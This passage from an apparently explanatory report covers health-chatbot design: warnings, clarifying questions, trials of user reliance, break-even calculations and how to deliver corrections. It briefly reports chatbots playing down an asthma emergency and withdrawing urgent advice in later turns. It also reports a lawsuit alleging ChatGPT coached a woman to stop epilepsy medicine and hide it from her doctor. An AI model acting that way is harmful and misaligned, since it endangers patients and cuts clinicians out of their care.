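The chatbot's questions made people more satisfied and more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. People were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the answer that the chatbot had asked about (60%) than in another part (43%). They may have assumed that the chatbot understood the part it had asked about.

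The researchers planted the same number of errors in both groups, so the experiment leaves out the main benefit of asking, a better answer. If the acceptance rates held for health questions, asking would have to prevent more than a quarter of faulty answers before people accepted fewer of them overall (0.39 ÷ 0.52 = 0.75). A good question about symptoms could well do that. The rates may differ for health questions, though, because someone worried about their health may check more carefully than a paid participant choosing a lock.

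Developers can combine a question with a warning. Before answering the woman with the sore knee, the chatbot could ask:

> Which other medicines do you take? Some blood pressure tablets and diuretics can make ibuprofen dangerous for your kidneys.

A user who ignores the chatbot's question has still read the warning. If she replies, the chatbot should list in its answer the medicines it took into account, so she can compare them with her own list. If her first message describes an emergency, the chatbot should tell her to get help before it asks anything.

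### An annotated answer

Suppose a 36-year-old man with asthma writes on a Saturday that he has been wheezing since the morning and has used his reliever inhaler four times without relief. He asks whether he can wait until Monday to see his doctor. The left-hand column, read from top to bottom, gives the full answer.

| Answer | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Don't wait until Monday. Go to an emergency department now. | This answers his question and comes first in case he stops reading. |
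| Your reliever should ease the wheezing within minutes. When it doesn't, an attack can get worse quickly, even if you can still speak in full sentences. | It tells him which symptom matters, and corrects the reasoning that ChatGPT Health used to play down the danger. |
| Call an ambulance if you're struggling to breathe or speak, your lips look blue or grey, you feel drowsy or confused, or you have no safe way to get there. | He can notice these signs without any equipment. The app adds the local emergency number. |
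| Take your inhaler with you, and follow your asthma plan or the leaflet for how much to use. | The dose is the claim most worth checking, so the answer sends him to a reliable source and doesn't give a number. |
| Go even if a later message here sounds more reassuring. | Chatbots in the *SIM-UT* tests withdrew urgent advice later in the conversation. |
| If you're worried about the cost, get help first and ask about the bill afterwards. | Cost could otherwise persuade him to wait. |

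The answer includes no links or follow-up questions, since these could delay him from leaving to get care. Some clinicians might consider it too cautious and accept care later the same day. A needless trip could cost him money and take several hours, but he could die if he delays.

If the inhaler had helped, the chatbot would need to ask how long the relief lasted. If the wheezing came back within four hours, he would still need urgent help. If it stayed away and he felt well, an appointment in the next day or two might be enough.

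## Testing the wording on users

A warning that lowers people's trust in a chatbot may only make them reject more answers, both right and wrong. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with risk cards couldn't rule this out. Developers can check by showing people real chatbot answers, some right and some wrong, and recording what they decide to do.

### What to measure

Trust affects whether people follow an AI's answers. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the correlation between people's trust in an AI and how often they switched to its answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. But in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trust made people more accurate when a chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A message that lowers trust in all of a chatbot's answers will therefore probably help some people avoid errors but lead others to reject correct answers.

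The goal is what researchers call appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes it as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Five measures cover most of it:

| Measure | What to record for the ibuprofen question |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | How many people would take the tablets after reading the invented four-hour rule |
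| Acceptance of right answers | How many would hold off after reading the correct warning about kidneys |
| Checking | Whether they looked elsewhere, where they looked, and whether they found the error |
| Care-seeking | Whether they would contact a pharmacist or doctor, and how soon |
| Recall | What they think the warning said, in their own words, once it is off the screen |

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recommends recording attempted and successful checks separately, because people can check an answer and still miss the error. Where people check also matters, because someone who checks one chatbot's answer with another may get the same mistake twice. In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* (Alzghaibi, 2026), a survey of 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure, 55%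 agreed that they use an AI chatbot to verify health information they see online.

Ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. On average, people rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, although the wrong answer about labetalol gave five times the correct starting dose. Labels showing the chatbot's confidence or sources changed people's trust slightly, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone would have acted on the answer, so it can't show whether a label would have prevented harm.

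### When a warning costs more than it saves

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. A new warning, when tested, cuts the share of wrong answers that users accept from 55% to 40%, and the share of right answers they accept from 85% to 78%.

| | Answers | Accepted without the warning | Accepted with the warning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 27.5 | 20 | 7.5 fewer |
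| Right | 950 | 807.5 | 741 | 66.5 fewer |

The warning prevents 7.5 bad acceptances and loses 66.5 good ones. It is worth showing only if a bad acceptance does about nine times as much harm as a good one does good (66.5 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 8.9). If e is the share of answers that are wrong, the general formula is

break-even ratio = [(1 − e) × fall in acceptance of right answers] ÷ [e × fall in acceptance of wrong answers]

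If 20% of answers were wrong, the same warning would stop users from accepting 30 wrong answers and 56 correct ones, so the ratio would fall to about two correct answers lost for each wrong one avoided. If only 1% were wrong, the ratio would be about 46 to one.

The warning isn't worthwhile for a routine question, such as what "benign" means, because a wrong answer is unlikely to do nine times as much harm as a right one does good. It probably is worthwhile for a question about a child's dose, because a parent who accepts a wrong dose could poison the child, while one who doubts a right dose loses a few minutes calling a pharmacist.

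However, a dangerous subject doesn't always justify a warning. If the chatbot correctly tells the man with asthma to go to an emergency department, a warning that makes him doubt the answer could kill him. The developer should therefore calculate acceptance separately for reassuring answers and answers that tell people to get help. A good warning lowers acceptance of false reassurance without making people doubt correct advice to get help. "Get emergency help if your inhaler isn't working, even if this chat tells you it can wait" should do this better than "This answer may be wrong".

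The calculation also depends on what people do after rejecting an answer. If 50 of the 66.5 lost acceptances end with a pharmacist giving the same advice, only 16.5 are really lost, and the ratio falls from about nine to just over two. This is another reason to say in the warning what people should do next. People who can't reach a pharmacist will still miss out on good advice more often.

The same warning becomes harder to justify as models improve. If an upgrade halves the error rate to 2.5% and people react to the warning as before, it prevents them from accepting 3.75 wrong answers but also 68.25 correct ones, or about 18 correct answers for each wrong one. The developer may then need to remove the warning from most answers and keep it only for subjects where an audit still finds serious errors.

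### Running the test

A test of this kind has six steps:

1. **Choose the answers.** Take them from the latest audit, with the clinicians' grades for correctness and severity. Include omissions as well as invented facts.
2. **Assign people to wordings at random.** One group sees the current notice, one sees none, and the others see the new versions. A further group has no AI and uses whatever it normally would, like the control group in the Oxford trial.
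3. **Record decisions before opinions.** Ask people what they would do next, and log any source they open. Questions about trust come later, because they reveal what the test is about.
4. **Ask what they remember.** Someone who recalls only "something about AI" has not learned which medicine to check.
5. **Tell everyone which answers were wrong** before they leave.
6. **Repeat the test after several weeks of use**, when the notice is no longer new.

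Researchers often make half the answers in an experiment wrong to get enough errors to study, but participants who notice this may become warier than ordinary patients. A developer can instead show each person one or two wrong answers in ten, then use the error rate from its audit in the calculation above.

The test also has to be large enough to detect the harm a warning does, because a small test is likely to find only the benefit. In the invented example, if each person judges one wrong answer and one right one, about 175 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, the fall from 55% to 40%. Detecting the harm, the fall from 85% to 78%, would take about 480 per group.

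Showing people bad medical advice carries an ethical risk. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* used only accurate health messages for this reason, so its results can't show how people respond to wrong ones. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, offers a reasonable compromise. Participants judged screenshots of conversations, some of which recommended unnecessary treatment. Afterwards, the researchers explained which treatments matched clinical guidelines and answered questions.

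The repeat test matters because people can learn about a risk without changing what they do. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged possible hallucinations and other problems in their own conversations. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of potential harms from AI, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. Developers can't plant dangerous answers in patients' real conversations, so they should invite patients back for a second controlled test.

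### What earlier experiments found

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of reducing overreliance in an experiment with 400 American adults. Participants answered hard logic questions, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. Some saw the advice alone, while others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or as an argument that left them to work out the answer. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the advice.

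| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| With the answer left implicit | 37% | 42% |

The disclaimer looks best because people accepted less wrong advice and rejected less right advice, but the second drop could easily be chance (p = .2). The disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good reliance to bad on the logic questions (p = .04), but not in a second task, where people guessed the number of beans in a jar. On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers clearly reduced overreliance. They may also have made people reject more right advice, but those increases were not significant.

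If the highlighting figures held for a chatbot that was wrong in 5% of its answers, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about 15 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good for highlighting to be worthwhile. This rough estimate agrees in direction with the earlier calculation from Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment.

The disclaimer result also conflicts with a trial on medical students, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning in that trial didn't change how the students responded to diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer was longer and told people what to do, and their logic questions needed no specialist knowledge. Either difference could explain the conflict. Patients often lack the knowledge to check an answer, so a general disclaimer may not help them much.

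More specific information seems more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people caught more errors after reading where an AI tends to fail. In another experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of it in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. These results support telling the woman with the sore knee that the chatbot may have missed one of her medicines, though neither experiment tested that notice.

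In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and the researchers suggest that software could find and highlight these inconsistencies. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people relied more on correct suggestions and less on incorrect ones when they were shown the AI's confidence. But none of the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested on medical questions improved accuracy, so developers can't assume that a confidence display will work in a health chatbot.

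Withholding doubtful answers can change how people treat the answers they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions. For some participants, the AI offered no advice on two of the first six. Everyone then got sound advice on the last two. Among people who considered themselves experts in finance, acceptance of that advice was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it never had. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

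All of the financial advice was sound, so the experiment measured only underreliance. Many patients are probably more like the people who didn't consider themselves experts. A developer whose chatbot declines risky questions should therefore check that patients still accept its good answers.

### Who must take part

Most of these experiments recruited people online, which is quick but leaves out many of the patients a warning has to reach. Bo and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers who had completed at least 50 online tasks. Denecke and Gabarron sought people aged 18 to 65, which would have excluded the 68-year-old woman with the sore knee. Only six of their 115 participants lacked confidence in understanding health information.

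Recruiting patients online doesn't solve this. Alzghaibi recruited participants through WhatsApp and Facebook groups for people with long-term illnesses. Only seven of the 475 had primary schooling or less, and only five were over 65.

Researchers also often exclude people who fail attention or comprehension checks. Wolczynski and colleagues dropped 145 of their 600 recruits for failing these checks or checks for automated responses. That makes sense in a study of how people respond to instructions they have understood, but a test of a public warning should include people who misread it, because their misreading is part of the result.

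A developer should set a minimum number for each group and report its results separately:

- **People with low health literacy.** Recruit through clinics, pharmacies and adult education classes, and offer to read the questions aloud.
- **Older people.** Include some over 75, and test on their own phones with their usual text size.
- **Speakers of other languages.** Test each translation. Alzghaibi had two translators work separately, a third translate the agreed version back into English, and 15 people try it out.
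- **Carers.** Ask them to decide for someone else, since they may not know every medicine that person takes.
- **People in distress.** Don't show dangerous answers to someone in crisis. Start with people who have recovered, and have a clinician present.

If a warning helps graduates but makes people with low health literacy reject good advice, the average could hide the harm.

### When to rewrite the warning

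When developers switch to a new model, they should test the warning again as well as repeat the audit, because people may respond to the new model's answers differently. They should also do both when they add a feature. Once a chatbot can read medical records, for example, users need to know that it can misread them. People using a voice feature may miss a notice that appears only on screen.

A credible report of harm calls for faster action. In October 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reported that a family was suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who had stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to keep to it even when she had seizures, according to *Don't Tell the Doctor* (Gueta, 2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet.

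A developer doesn't need to wait for a court to decide whether such allegations are true. It can search for similar conversations, block instructions for stopping the medicine, and show a notice that doesn't depend on the model:

> Don't stop or reduce epilepsy medicine without your doctor's advice, even if this chat suggests it. Stopping suddenly can cause life-threatening seizures.

The last clause of the first sentence is there because "talk to your doctor" is weak protection if the chatbot has advised the user not to. The developer can show this notice immediately and test it afterwards.

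### Telling people that an earlier answer was wrong

Gueta reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying newer versions of ChatGPT are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. That may protect future users, but it doesn't help someone still following advice from an older version. Withdrawing a feature has the same limit. In January 2026, Google removed its AI summaries for some searches about normal liver test results after the Guardian reported that they could mislead patients, but anyone who had already read one could still believe it.

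A chatbot company can often do more, because it may have a record of who received the answer. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested how to deliver a correction. They had 120 people talk to a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the conversation, the correction came from the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page.

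All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. People rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, and about 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere. Some saw self-correction as a sign of honesty.

The researchers treat this as a reason for chatbots to correct themselves, but it is also a reason for care in a health product, because a patient may need to trust the chatbot less after a dangerous mistake. The corrections in the study came within a single session of about 15 minutes, while a real one might arrive weeks later, after the patient has acted. A developer could put the correction in the original conversation, so the patient can see which answer it replaces, and link to an independent source.

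Sen and Lee used a "truth sandwich", which puts the facts before and after the false claim. If the woman with the sore knee had received the invented four-hour rule, the correction might be:

> Don't take ibuprofen with lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide unless a doctor or pharmacist has told you it's safe for you. On 3 November, this chatbot told you it was safe if you left four hours between the tablets. That was wrong. Taking these drugs together can injure your kidneys, however you space them. If you've been taking ibuprofen, stop taking it and call a pharmacist or doctor today.

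She may not open the conversation again, so the developer should also send an email or phone notification. This can read "Important correction to a health answer we gave you" and leave out the names of her medicines to protect her privacy. If she doesn't open it and the error could cause serious harm, the developer should try another way to reach her.

Some users won't have an account, so a serious error also needs a public notice that gives the dates and the kind of question affected. A correct help page alone isn't enough. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.
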